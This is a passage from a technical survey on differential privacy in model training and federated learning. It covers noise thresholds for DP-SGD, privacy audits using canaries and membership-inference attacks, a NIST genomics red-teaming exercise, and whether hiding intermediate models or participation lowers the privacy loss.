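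Increasing the batch size from 128 to 1,024 raised the noisy model's accuracy after 25 passes from 43.4% to 67.0%. It also improved the privacy bound. Larger batches mean fewer rounds per pass, so the threshold is higher, and the accountant's minimum ε falls from 219.2 to 153.0. Neither ε offers meaningful protection, but accuracy and privacy improved together, so the small-batch results don't show a fixed trade-off between them. With 4,096 images per batch, however, there are only 12 updates per pass, and even the noiseless model reached just 54.5% after 25 passes.

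Federated learning on phones dilutes the noise much further. The British English Gboard model's σ of 7 is about 24 times the threshold for 390 rounds. But with 6,500 phones per round, the noise in each round's average is only about 0.0011C per entry, roughly half as much as in the CIFAR-10 experiment with batches of 128.

A few hospitals can't dilute the noise in this way, and they usually join every round, so the adversary doesn't have to search for the rounds they joined. After T rounds, the adversary's strength can reach √T/σ. Keeping it at 1 after 100 rounds would take σ = 10, but σ = 1 already overwhelms a sum from five hospitals. Protecting against the worst-case adversary therefore takes far more noise here than the theorem's threshold suggests.

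### Above the threshold

The theorem rules out strong privacy when the noise is below the threshold, but exceeding the threshold doesn't guarantee privacy. In an example by Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, σ is 0.5, more than twice the threshold of 0.23 for a pass of 10,000 rounds. At δ = 10⁻⁶, ε is still above 10.99 with shuffling. It is below 1.96 with Poisson sampling, because the other records no longer reveal the target's round. Chua and colleagues warn that many developers shuffle their data but report the ε for Poisson sampling, which can make training look much more private than it is.

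The threshold also covers only one pass, but the accuracy experiments used it for up to 25. If the software shuffles once and repeats the same order in all E passes, the adversary can add up its numbers for each batch. This is equivalent to a single pass with noise σ/√E, so the threshold rises by a factor of √E. For 25 passes over CIFAR-10 in batches of 128, it would be about 1.45 instead of 0.29. Ertan and van Dijk leave open how the threshold changes when the software reshuffles before every pass.

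The accuracy lost to a meaningful guarantee depends on how well someone can train a model at a small, stated ε, so the accuracy figures at the threshold don't measure it. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Rao, Hawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports 56.4% accuracy for standard DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1. This is 13 points more than Ertan and van Dijk's ResNet-18 reached with batches of 128, where ε was at least 219. The networks and training methods differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise, but it does show that private training in general isn't limited to the low accuracy at the threshold.

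Rao and colleagues report much higher figures for their own method, 82.96% at ε = 1 and 88.17% at ε = 4, with δ = 10⁻⁵ and no pretraining. The previous best at ε = 4 was 78.37%. Their method randomises the class probabilities that the network produces for each training image instead of adding noise to the gradients. Its guarantee is weaker than DP-SGD's because it protects the images but treats their labels as public, and the label of a medical scan could be the diagnosis.

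It is also unclear how well this guarantee would carry over to federated learning. The weight update depends on the image through both the network's output probabilities and its inner layers, and the method adds no noise to the inner layers. An adversary who sees every update might therefore learn more than the stated ε suggests.

Comparisons like these need care because results often rely on different public data for pretraining, and because a tighter accountant can make an unchanged training method look better. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026) raise both problems in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*. They recommend comparing methods at fixed values of ε (1, 3, 5 and 8) and naming the accountant. They also doubt that progress on everyday photographs carries over to medical images, where privacy matters more.

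### How much of the limit comes from the adversary's knowledge

Ertan and van Dijk attribute the limit in their theorem to the adversary model rather than to a flaw in DP-SGD. In that model, the attacker has arbitrary side information and sees every noisy update. They suggest studying privacy notions with weaker requirements, such as PAC privacy, as well as changes to clipping and training schedules.

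We can check this view with the earlier formula for the eavesdropper. An eavesdropper who doesn't know the other contributions faces the same search over M rounds, but with a shift of s instead of 1/σ. In the two-weight example, with the CIFAR-10 threshold of σ = 0.29 and 390 rounds, s is only 0.96 if the target's gradient lies along the axis on which the others vary. The eavesdropper's advantage is then at most about 0.03 with any test, compared with at least 0.45 for the worst-case adversary, so almost all of this target's exposure comes from the assumed knowledge.

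If the target's gradient lies along the other axis, s is still 3.45 and the eavesdropper does as well as the worst-case adversary. Ngo and colleagues' argument about large models also applies here. If the 127 other records in a batch vary independently, they add almost nothing to the noise in at least one of ResNet-18's 11 million directions, so they barely protect a record whose gradient points in that direction.

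The limit therefore comes only partly from the adversary model. Assuming a less informed adversary would justify less noise for typical records, but unusual ones would still need as much noise as the theorem requires, even against an eavesdropper. Training adds the same noise for everyone in a batch, so a designer who wants to protect the unusual records can't reduce the noise much by assuming the adversary knows less.

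## How close do measured attacks come to the proved bound?

A proved ε limits what any attacker could achieve, but it doesn't show that an attacker can reach that limit. In a privacy audit, the auditor attacks real training runs, counts how often the attack succeeds, and calculates the smallest ε consistent with that success, known as the empirical ε. If the empirical ε is close to the proved ε, a better proof can't lower the proved ε much for that kind of attacker. If it exceeds the proved ε, either the proof or the software contains a mistake.

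### From guesses to an empirical ε

The auditor chooses a target example, usually called a canary, and trains many models with it and many without it. An attack examines each model and guesses whether the canary was present. Differential privacy limits the probability of every set of outputs, including the set for which the attack answers "present", so

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, and therefore ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR),

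where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The outputs for which the attack answers "absent" give a second bound, ε ≥ ln((1 − FPR − δ)/(1 − TPR)), and the auditor uses the larger of the two.

In one 2021 experiment, Nasr and colleagues trained classifiers on the CIFAR-10 photographs with a proved ε of 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The attack classified the canary as present if the finished model's loss on it was unusually low. Its true positive rate was 0.017 and its false positive rate was 0.002. Putting these rates directly into the formula gives ln(8.5), or about 2.1.

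A false positive rate of 0.002 in 1,000 runs means only two false positives, and chance could easily have produced five. The auditor therefore replaces each measured rate with a confidence limit. With 1,000 runs of each kind and 95% confidence overall, the false positive rate could be as high as 0.0072 and the true positive rate as low as 0.0099. The ratio of true positive rate to false positive rate then drops to about 1.4, and its logarithm to about 0.3. The paper reports 0.31, less than a tenth of the proved ε. The strongest attack that ε = 4 allows could have had a true positive rate of about 0.11 at the measured false positive rate of 0.002.

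The number of runs also limits the ε an audit can certify. If an attack makes no mistakes in 1,000 runs with the canary and 1,000 without it, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.0037, because an attack with that rate has a 2.5% chance of making no mistakes in 1,000 runs (0.9963¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.025). The auditor can therefore certify an ε of only ln(0.9963/0.0037) = 5.60, even for a model with no privacy at all. Certifying an ε of 8 this way would take about 11,000 flawless runs of each kind, and an ε of 10 about 81,000. The experiments with this simplest attack already took 3,000 GPU hours.

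### Six adversaries

Nasr and colleagues used this method to test which of the powers assumed in the proof help an attacker. They tested six adversaries on CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Purchase (shopping records). The figures below come from different datasets and different values of ε, so they don't form a single series.

| Adversary | Sees | Chooses | Empirical ε |
|---|---|---|---|
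| Query access | The final model's answers | Nothing; the canary is a random record | 0.31 at ε = 4 (CIFAR-10) |
| Crafted example | The final model | One training example | Within about a factor of ten of the bound |
| Crafted example, all models | Every intermediate model | One training example | 0.25 at ε = 2 (Purchase) |
| Adaptive examples | Every intermediate model | A new example at each step | 0.37 at ε = 2 (Purchase) |
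| Chosen gradient | Every intermediate model | The canary's gradient | 0.3 at ε = 1 |
| Chosen dataset | Every intermediate model | The gradient, all other data and the learning rate | 3.6 at ε = 4 |

With query access, the attack did no better than chance on MNIST, perhaps because one more handwritten digit hardly changes a model already trained on thousands like it. A crafted example is easier to detect. The attacker trains stand-in models on similar data and alters an image until they get it badly wrong, so that a model has to change noticeably to learn it. Seeing the intermediate models helped only slightly, because the attacker just averaged the crafted example's loss over them or took the maximum. An adaptive attacker used that access better by designing a new example at each step whose effect on the model would show up in the loss on a separate test example.

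In the chosen-gradient attack, the attacker inserts a gradient directly instead of supplying an example. The attacker finds the weights that move least during training and adds a watermark to them, a vector of length C that pushes half of these weights up and half down. The attacker then detects the watermark by measuring each update's component along this vector. Other records' gradients are small in these weights but not zero, so they add noise to the measurement.

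The chosen-dataset attack removes that interference. The attacker labels the training data with the starting model's predictions, so the model already fits all of it and the gradients vanish. Noise would soon move the weights and bring the gradients back, so the attacker also sets the learning rate to zero. The model learns nothing, but the privacy proof covers any dataset and any learning rate, so the bound still applies. The attacker now knows that the other records contribute zero, and therefore knows K, the sum of everyone else's contributions, just as the worst-case adversary does. Only the watermark and Gaussian noise remain, and the attack gets 90% of the way to the bound.

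Nasr and colleagues consider the chosen-gradient attack possible in federated learning because clients control the gradients they send and the server sees every intermediate model. The server can clip a client's gradient but can't easily check that it came from real data, particularly under secure aggregation. However, a client that plants a watermark exposes only its own participation. The result matters for honest clients if their updates happen to stand out as clearly as a watermark, or if a malicious server can make them stand out by sending a doctored model.

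### A loose bound or a weak attack?

Nasr and colleagues gave two possible explanations for an empirical ε below the proved bound. The bound may be too pessimistic, or the attack may be too weak. A single audit can't show which is right, but a better attack with the same access can. If its empirical ε reaches the bound, the earlier attack was weak.

For adversaries who see every update, measured attacks came close to the proved bound within two years. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues note in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) that the 2021 chosen-gradient attack had shown an ε of less than 1 on CIFAR-10 when the proved ε was 8. Their own audit, also with a chosen gradient and ordinary data, showed an ε of about 7.

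The largest improvement was in the statistics. With a tiny δ, the value of ε depends on rare outputs, which an auditor could need millions of runs to observe. But if Gaussian noise causes the attack's errors, common outputs reveal the whole trade-off curve. For any point on that curve, the strength μ introduced earlier is

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − Φ⁻¹(FNR),

where FNR is the false negative rate. Take an attack with a false positive rate of 0.23 and a false negative rate of 0.69, on training with a proved ε of 1. The usual formula gives ln(0.31/0.23) = 0.3, however many runs the auditor performs. The Gaussian formula gives μ = 0.74 − 0.50 = 0.24, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.9 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The attack was nearly as good as possible all along. In a test on the worst-case dataset, the usual formula needed 100 million observations to get close to the bound, and the Gaussian one needed 1,000.

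The audit also collects observations much faster because it treats each training step as a separate experiment. The canary is a gradient with a single non-zero entry of size C. At each step, the audit computes one noisy gradient with the canary and one without, and measures both along the canary's direction. Two training runs supply thousands of observations. The table shows the results for a CIFAR-10 network that reached 79% accuracy at ε = 8.

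| Proved ε | Usual formula | Trade-off curve | Trade-off curve, Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 1.37 | 3.40 | 3.73 |
| 8 | 3.63 | 5.80 | 7.09 |
| 16 | 5.25 | 11.14 | 13.95 |

The last two columns differ only in how they express uncertainty. A Bayesian interval assumes a prior distribution for the error rates, so it doesn't give quite the same guarantee as a classical confidence limit.

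Results were similar for shopping records and even for random images, so the attack doesn't need a chosen dataset. A canary with one non-zero entry is almost perpendicular to the other gradients, like the target on the second axis in the earlier two-weight example. The attacker doesn't need to know K when K has almost no component in the canary's direction.

The attacker may not need to choose the gradient. When the attacker instead crafted training examples and saw every update, the audit was still nearly tight for ε below 10 on one network design, though much weaker on another. In these tests, auditing only the first 250 of 2,500 steps gave a higher empirical ε than auditing the full run, because later updates revealed less about the canary.

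These figures depend partly on the theory they are meant to test. The auditor measures single steps and uses the proof's composition rules to calculate ε for the whole run, so a fault in how the software samples its batches could go unnoticed. The Gaussian curve also extrapolates far beyond the observed errors. In another experiment, the team clipped gradients without adding noise, trained 1,000 models with a canary and 1,000 without, and reported an empirical ε between 23.4 and 41.0. The highest ε this method could have reported was 44.0, compared with 5.60 for the usual formula with the same number of runs. The attack clearly separated the two groups, so clipping alone gave little protection, but the exact figures mean less without Gaussian noise.

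The extra precision is valuable for finding bugs. The team tested faulty software with a claimed ε of 1.27. When the software clipped the average gradient instead of each individual one, the new audit gave an ε above 35. Older methods gave values below 10, which might have led a reader to think some privacy remained. When the software added slightly too little noise, the new audit detected the fault at a true ε of 1.57, while older methods still missed it at 2.17.

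Attacks on the final model have improved too. The 2023 team measured an ε of only about 1.6, against a proved 8, when the attacker could insert one example and see only the finished model. In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) measured 4.96 on the full CIFAR-10 dataset and 6.48 on MNIST, both against a proved 10, by choosing starting weights that made the canary easier to detect. The proof permits any starting weights, and in federated learning the server supplies them. Much of the earlier gap therefore came from weak attacks, though some of the improvement came from letting the attacker choose the starting weights.

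A more recent gap has no settled explanation. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) added a filter that uses the privately trained model to identify and remove suspicious examples during training. They proved that the filter leaves the guaranteed ε unchanged, and it reduced accuracy only slightly. With the filter in place, standard audits that insert an example and inspect the final model gave an empirical ε of about 0. They conclude that either the true privacy is better than the proof shows or current audits miss some leakage.

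The second explanation is plausible because canaries are deliberately unusual and the filter is good at removing them. An example that the model never trains on leaves no trace, but this doesn't directly show how exposed the remaining examples are. Modi and colleagues checked some of the remaining examples and found none as exposed as a canary in unfiltered training. They also designed canaries to get past the filter, and these still gave a lower empirical ε than unfiltered training did, though neither test rules out a better attack.

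### Choosing the best threshold after the fact

Most attacks compute a score and classify the target as present when the score passes a threshold. Many auditors try every threshold on their results and report the highest empirical ε. That value partly reflects chance, so the stated confidence no longer holds. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, found this practice in the 2023 audit by Nasr and colleagues, in the black-box audit of 2024 and in early methods that use a single training run. Nasr and colleagues had acknowledged in 2023 that such bounds are technically invalid, but followed what had become common practice.

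Dorseuil and colleagues recalculated earlier results with valid methods and got lower bounds 5% to 93% smaller. Uncorrected audits produced lower bounds above the proved ε up to four times as often as their stated confidence allowed. Few people had noticed the error, because most audit results were so far below the proved ε that an inflated figure still looked plausible. As attacks get closer to the bound, the same error could make correct software look faulty.

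One remedy is to choose the threshold on half of the results and measure on the other half. Another is to fix a list of thresholds in advance and divide the permitted error among them. Dividing it among 20 thresholds lowers the ceiling for 1,000 flawless runs of each kind from 5.60 to about 5.0. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026), an audit of user-level privacy, divides a total permitted error of 5% among four error-rate bounds for each of five canaries.

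### Auditing in one run

Training a large model even twice can be too expensive. In 2023, Steinke and colleagues introduced an audit that needs only one training run. The auditor prepares many canaries and flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, the auditor scores every canary, guesses that those with the highest scores were included and those with the lowest were left out, and makes no guess about the rest.

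Each canary has a 50% chance of being included. If δ = 0, differential privacy can raise the odds by a factor of at most e^ε, so each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). That limit is 73% for ε = 1 and 98% for ε = 4. If the attack gets 90 out of 100 guesses right, the true success rate is at least 83.6% with 95% confidence, so ε is at least 1.6. Even 1,000 correct guesses out of 1,000 would show only that ε is at least about 5.8. The scores aren't independent because they all come from one model, but Steinke and colleagues proved that the bound on the number of correct guesses still holds.

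*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 papers and found that one-run audits of DP-SGD still fell short of the proved bound, even when the auditor could see every update and choose gradients. The best measured an ε of about 4.5 when the proved ε was 8. One-run audits came close to the bound for simpler algorithms, such as a single release of a noisy sum, but the leading method needed millions of canaries.

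Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, argue that much of the remaining gap came from turning each score into a yes-or-no guess, which throws away information. Their audit measures every noisy gradient along a canary's direction and sums the results into one number per canary. It then fits separate Gaussian curves to the numbers for included and omitted canaries, and calculates ε from the two curves. On CIFAR-10 with a proved ε of 8, the audit estimated an ε of about 6.7, compared with 4.7 for an improved guessing method and 3.3 for the original one.

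So weak statistics explain much of the earlier gap in one-run audits as well. But the new figure is a valid lower bound only if its model of the scores is right. The model assumes that the canary's gradient always has length C and that the other gradients have no component along it. The canary's design guarantees the first condition, and the experiments supported the second.

*Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) drops the coin flips, so an auditor can examine an already trained model. This makes the statistics harder. For instance, if the examples used in training are older than those left out, an attack might be detecting their age rather than their membership.

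### Auditing whole clients

Repeated training is even less practical in federated learning, because thousands of phones would have to take part in the same run a thousand times. Client-level audits therefore add artificial clients to a single run. Maddock and colleagues do this with the canary described earlier and measure each round separately.

Andrew and colleagues (2024) instead gave each artificial client, or canary, a random direction as its update. In a model with many weights, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the other updates, so the auditor needs neither the other clients' data nor a specially designed example. After a round, the auditor computes the cosine of the angle between each canary's update and the noisy aggregate. For canaries that didn't take part, the cosines have mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d, where d is the number of weights. Taking part shifts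 a canary's cosine by C/‖a‖, where ‖a‖ is the length of the aggregate.

If the noise dominates, ‖a‖ is about Cσ√d, and the shift is 1/(σ√d), or 1/σ standard deviations. The worst-case adversary gets a signal of the same strength in one round. With a million weights and σ = 7, the standard deviation is 0.001 and the shift is about 0.00014, so the auditor needs many canaries to measure it.

Annamalai and colleagues classify both client-level audits as loose. The client-level bound may still be tight, because one-run audits of ordinary training also looked loose until their statistical methods improved.

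### The NIST genomics exercise

In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a red-teaming event in which contestants attacked federated models trained on genetic data. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (Bertoli, 2026) describes an entry that came first in two of the three privacy settings. The models predicted the seed-coat colour of soybean plants from 125,767 gene variants. Four clients each trained on a separate part of the data, and a fifth part was not used for training.

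The attacker was the server, colluding with one of the clients. It could query each client's model, knew the training settings and had three sets of complete records:

- "relevant" records, which a client might or might not have used
- "external" records, which no client had used
- 73 "challenge" records, each to be assigned to the right client or to none.

The colluding client told the server which of these records it had trained on. This is far less than the worst-case adversary knows, but the server could also examine each client's model separately, an advantage that secure aggregation would remove.

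Bertoli trained seven attack models to recognise members from a client model's predictions. An eighth model was trained to combine their scores with the client model's loss, using the colluding client's records for the correct labels. The clients trained for 100 passes over their data, without noise, with ε = 200 or with ε = 10. The colluding client's records included 13 members. The last column gives the share of these that the attack found with at most one false positive among 103 non-members.

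| Setting | Challenge records assigned correctly | Best rival entry | Members found at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 53.4% | 27.4% | 46% |
| ε = 200 | 38.4% | 28.8% | 31% |
| ε = 10 | 24.7% | 27.4% | 0% |

Assigning the challenge records at random would get about 26% of them right. The lead over the best rival was statistically significant without noise but not at ε = 200. Without noise, a simpler attack based only on the loss found 92% of the members. At ε = 200 it found none, while the combined attack still found 31%.

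Bertoli doesn't convert these results into an empirical ε, and the sample is too small for a useful one. At ε = 200, the attack found four of the 13 members with one false positive. Treated as independent trials, these counts would certify an ε of only about 0.5. Even a perfect attack on 13 members and 103 non-members couldn't certify more than about 3.1. The experiment therefore couldn't have come near a bound of 10, let alone 200, so the gap isn't evidence that those bounds are loose.

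The conditions were also unusual. With so many gene variants and at most 95 relevant records per client, 100 passes make a model more likely to memorise its data, which helps the attacker. In a separate simulation with 1 to 20 local passes per round, models without noise reached about 93% accuracy after 50 rounds. Models with noise reached 80% to 85% at ε = 200, but only 16% to 47% at ε = 10. Random guessing would give about 25%. The attack may therefore have failed at ε = 10 partly because the models had learned very little about anyone's data.

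## Does hiding intermediate models or participation help?

Audits usually estimate an ε close to the proved value when the attacker sees every update, but well below it when the attacker sees only the finished model. Standard proofs assume the adversary has every intermediate model, so they give the same ε for both attackers. Many proofs also assume that the adversary doesn't know which rounds used the target's data. The server that trains a keyboard model can normally see both the intermediate models and who participated in each round, while someone who downloads the finished model can't see either.

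### Why proofs count every round

*Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) explains that the usual proof bounds the adversary's success in a single round, then uses composition to add up the losses from all rounds. In *Privacy Amplification by Iteration*, Feldman, Mironov and colleagues (2018) noted that all then existing proofs of the sharper composition rules let the adversary see every intermediate output, even if the algorithm never publishes it.

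A simple example shows how much this assumption can matter. Suppose a model has a single weight and trains for 100 rounds with C = 1 and σ = 1. The target takes part only in the first round and adds 1 to the weight. Suppose also that the other clients' updates don't depend on the current weight and that the adversary knows these updates. The final weight then contains the target's contribution of 1 plus the sum of 100 draws of noise, which has a standard deviation of 10. The final-model adversary, who sees only this weight, gets a signal of strength 0.1 and an advantage of at most 0.04. An adversary who sees every model can isolate the first round by subtraction, which gives a signal of strength 1 and an advantage of 0.38.

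If the target instead adds 1 in all 100 rounds, the signal grows to 100 while the noise stays at 10, so the final-model adversary gets a strength of 10. The adversary with every model gets √100/σ, which is also 10. In this simple setting, hiding the intermediate models helps a phone that joins once but not a hospital that joins every round.

### When early contributions fade

In real training, the target's first update changes the model, which changes everyone's later updates. The shape of the loss function determines whether this initial difference grows or shrinks. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), as in logistic regression, and its slope changes gradually, a sufficiently small gradient step never moves two models further apart.

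Feldman and colleagues used this property to analyse a single pass over the data, with one noisy step per record. Replacing a record shifts the model by at most 2ηC, where η is the learning rate. If m steps remain, counting the record's own, the proof uses the noise in each step to hide 1/m of the shift. Privacy loss grows with the square of the shift being hidden, so each step contributes 1/m² of the loss from hiding the whole shift in one step, and the m steps together contribute 1/m. Convexity ensures that the part not yet hidden doesn't grow from step to step.

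The privacy loss here is a Rényi loss, which measures the difference between two output distributions by a weighted average and converts to the usual ε and δ. The last record gets no benefit, while a record with 99 steps after it has a hundredth of the last record's loss. The order of the records can be public. An engineer could end the run on public data so that no private record comes last. *From Noisy Fixed-Point Iterations to Private ADMM for Centralized and Federated Learning* (2023) applies the same theorem to another training method, ADMM.

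The benefit of hiding intermediate models depends on releasing the last model rather than an average. Engineers often release an average of several models, and *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2020) shows that this can undo the protection. In its example, the process keeps its starting value for a while, adding noise at every step, and then resets to zero. The last output is pure noise, but the average still reveals the starting value.

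Training usually makes several passes over the data, so a record used early in one pass is used again in the next. Chourasia, Ye and Shokri (2021), in *Differential Privacy Dynamics of Langevin Diffusion and Noisy Gradient Descent*, proved that the final model's privacy loss still approaches a ceiling if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex. Strong convexity means the loss function curves upwards at least as much as some fixed parabola, so each sufficiently small step pulls two models closer together by a fixed proportion. Unlike in the one-weight example, a record's old contributions therefore fade even if it takes part in every step.

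Altschuler and Talwar (2022), in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, needed only ordinary convexity and smoothness, provided that the weights stay within a region of diameter D. Up to a constant factor, and for a wide range of settings, the Rényi loss of order α after T steps is

α (q²/σ²) · min(T, Dn/(Cη)),

where n is the number of records and q is the share of them in each batch. The loss grows with T at first, as in the standard analysis, but stops growing after about Dn/(Cη) steps. One record moves the model by about Cη/n per step on average, so this is roughly how long two runs on neighbouring datasets would need to reach opposite ends of the region. Before that point, the bound is no better than the standard one. With 50,000 records and D, C and η all equal to 1, the loss levels off after about 50,000 steps. In batches of 500, that is 500 passes over the data.

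### Neural networks can store their history

Neural networks have non-convex losses, so training can move two nearly identical models apart if they start on opposite sides of a ridge. Later training can therefore amplify an early difference instead of hiding it. Altschuler and Talwar doubted that their kind of argument could work without convexity.

*It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) proved that there are loss functions for which hiding the intermediate models does not improve privacy. The proof constructs a loss whose gradients carry out the adversary's best test during training. The weights store a running score of how likely the target is to be present, and the gradient at each step updates this score with the latest evidence. The final model therefore leaks exactly as much as the whole sequence of models, and an audit confirmed this.

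Nobody would train a useful model with this loss, so the result doesn't show that ordinary networks leak as much. Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024), in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, came closer to ordinary training by auditing image classifiers on CIFAR-10. Their attacker picks one weight at random before training and inserts a gradient of length C that affects only that weight. After training, it measures how far the weight has moved. The other gradients barely disturb this measurement, as with the similar canary that Nasr and colleagues used in 2023.

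When the attacker inserted this gradient at every step, the empirical ε matched the proved bound, so hiding the intermediate models gave no protection, as in the one-weight example. However, an ordinary client's updates change direction during training, which makes their combined effect on the final model harder to detect. When the attacker inserted the gradient only every fifth or twenty-fifth step, in longer runs with the same number of insertions, the empirical ε fell below the bound.

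Cebere and colleagues then simulated a more powerful attacker, who acts only in the first of 25 steps but also chooses the loss function. Later gradients push a single weight up by the maximum amount if it is above a threshold and down if it is below, so a small initial difference determines where the weight ends up. When batches were large relative to the noise, the final weight revealed as much as the first update. With small batches, the leakage settled at a lower level but never reached zero.

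By this measure, a Gboard round with 6,500 phones and σ = 7 counts as a large batch, so hiding the intermediate models couldn't reduce ε in a guarantee that covers every possible loss function. But the worst case would require thousands of phones to push the model in a direction set by one phone's earlier update, which is hard to imagine with real typing data.

### An estimate for ordinary training

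*The Last Iterate Advantage* (Steinke, Nasr and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to estimate the final model's leakage without training a model. The method assumes that the loss is linear, so gradients don't depend on the current model, and the final model is a sum of gradients and noise. If the target joins each of T steps with probability q, its total contribution is C times a binomial random number with mean Tq, and the total noise has standard deviation Cσ√T. An accountant can calculate ε exactly for this linear case, but the result is only an estimate for neural networks.

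They compared this estimate with the standard bound and with audits of the final model. The table gives their results for image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and for Gemma 2, a language model fine-tuned on conversations.

| Model | Batch size | Proved ε, all models visible | Estimated ε, final model only | Empirical ε, final model only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 4,096 | 8 | 6.34 | 1.7 |
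| CIFAR-10 classifier | 512 | 12 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 256 | 14 | 6.7 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 2,048 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 | 1,024 | 14 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 | 512 | 26 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

Smaller batches raised the proved ε to as much as 26 but barely changed the other two figures or the accuracy. Steinke and colleagues therefore question the common advice to use very large batches for privacy, at least when no outsider sees the intermediate models.

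The low empirical values could still reflect weak attacks. For Gemma 2, the canaries were tokens that didn't occur in the conversations, and Steinke and colleagues left designing better ones to later work. In a separate experiment, they set all the other gradients to zero and ran the process 100,000 times with the canary and 100,000 times without it. The empirical ε then came close to the estimate, except in very short runs. A rigorous bound for the final model that covers such datasets could therefore hardly be lower than the estimate.

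The estimate is also not a guarantee. Steinke and colleagues built counterexamples, including one in which the weights act as a memory with a separate slot for each round. They consider such cases highly contrived, and no attack on their realistic training runs exceeded the estimate.

### Which models a federated server lacks

An ordinary federated server computes every intermediate model, so none of these results reduces the ε that applies to it. Feldman and colleagues say that their approach rules out sharing intermediate updates, a standard step in federated learning. Adding up the privacy losses from all rounds is correct for the server and for a hospital that receives the model every round.

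But a server doesn't see the models a client produces between local steps. *Topology-Aware Differential Privacy in Hierarchical Federated Learning* (Rangwala, Sinnott and Buyya, 2025) points out that local steps don't affect client-level accounting, because each client releases one clipped, noisy update per round. Record-level accounting counts every local step as a separate release. If a hospital adds noise at each local step and sends only the end result, the standard ε is calculated as if the server had also received the intermediate models. Final-model bounds could then apply within each round, under the same conditions on the loss.

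Trusted hardware could hide more. In Google's 2026 system, phones encrypt their data, and a program sealed inside trusted hardware trains on it. If the program released only the final model, the company operating the server would be in the same position as the final-model adversary, as long as the hardware kept the program sealed.

Research on wireless federated learning has produced different privacy bounds for the server and for outsiders. In over-the-air training, devices transmit at the same time, their radio signals add up on the way to the base station, which acts as the server, and channel noise helps protect privacy. Liang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy as a Perk*, proved a client-level bound that stops growing with the number of rounds, even for non-convex losses, provided the loss is smooth and the weights stay in a bounded region. Chen, Liang and Tu (2026),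 in *When Differential Privacy Meets Wireless Federated Learning*, proved a similar record-level bound. Both bounds cover only an outsider who sees the finished model. Liang and colleagues list earlier analyses that treat the base station as the adversary, and their bounds keep growing with the number of rounds.

Even for outsiders, the new ceiling on privacy loss may be too high to be useful. Because the weights can't leave the bounded region, the noise in the last round can hide all earlier rounds, but the resulting privacy loss grows with the region's width. With the settings from Chen and colleagues' plots (D = 0.5, C = 2, η = 0.1), a steady channel and one local step per round, Liang and colleagues' formula improves on the standard bound after 144 rounds for eight devices and about 19,000 rounds for a hundred. This threshold also grows exponentially with the number of local steps.

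### What secret participation is worth

The second possible secret is which rounds the target joined. Suppose it joins a round with probability q, and the adversary can't tell whether it did. For any set of outputs, let p₁ be the probability of an output in that set if the target joins, and p₀ the probability if it doesn't. If the round is ε-differentially private with δ = 0, then p₁ ≤ e^ε · p₀. Averaging over the two possibilities gives

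q p₁ + (1 − q) p₀ ≤ (1 + q(e^ε − 1)) p₀.

The left side is the probability when the target is in the population from which the server draws, and p₀ is the probability when it isn't. Their ratio is at most 1 + q(e^ε − 1), and a similar calculation shows that the reverse ratio is no larger. The round therefore satisfies differential privacy with

ε′ = ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)).

This is amplification by sampling. With q = 0.01 and ε = 1, ε′ is 0.017. Sampling reduces ε by a smaller proportion when the noise is weak. It can never lower ε by more than ln(1/q), which is 4.6 for this q, so an ε of 10 falls only to 5.4.

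A server that knows the target took part in a round compares p₁ with p₀ directly, without averaging over whether the target took part, so the guarantee for that round is ε = 1. If the server knows the target missed a round, that round's aggregate reveals nothing about the target's data beyond what earlier rounds already revealed.

Over 1,000 rounds, the target would take part about ten times. Adding up the losses is too pessimistic when there are many small ones, because evidence for and against the target's presence partly cancels. It would make secrecy look useless, giving 1,000 × 0.017 = 17 compared with 10 for ten known rounds. Gaussian noise allows a more precise calculation of the adversary's advantage. The table uses q = 0.01, σ = 1 and 1,000 rounds, and assumes that the target's updates all have full length and the same direction, that updates don't depend on the current model and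 that the adversary knows everyone else's contributions.

| What the adversary sees | Target's rounds secret | Target's ten rounds known |
|---|---|---|
| Only the final model | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Every model | 0.16 | 0.89 |

In this example, hiding either the intermediate models or the list of participants protects the target almost as well as hiding both. An adversary with every model but no list has to look for ten small shifts among 1,000 noisy numbers. One with the list but only the final model can't separate the target's ten rounds from the rest. An adversary with both can add up the ten relevant rounds and ignore the other 990.

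### The server picks the participants

A federated server normally has access to both the intermediate models and the list of participating clients. It chooses the clients or accepts their connections, and secure aggregation hides the contents of their messages but not who sent them. Hiding participation would require clients to send dummy messages. Feldman and colleagues note that on an untrusted network, essentially every client would have to communicate in every round, which they consider an unreasonable amount of communication. For a keyboard with hundreds of millions of users, nearly all of that traffic would be dummy messages.

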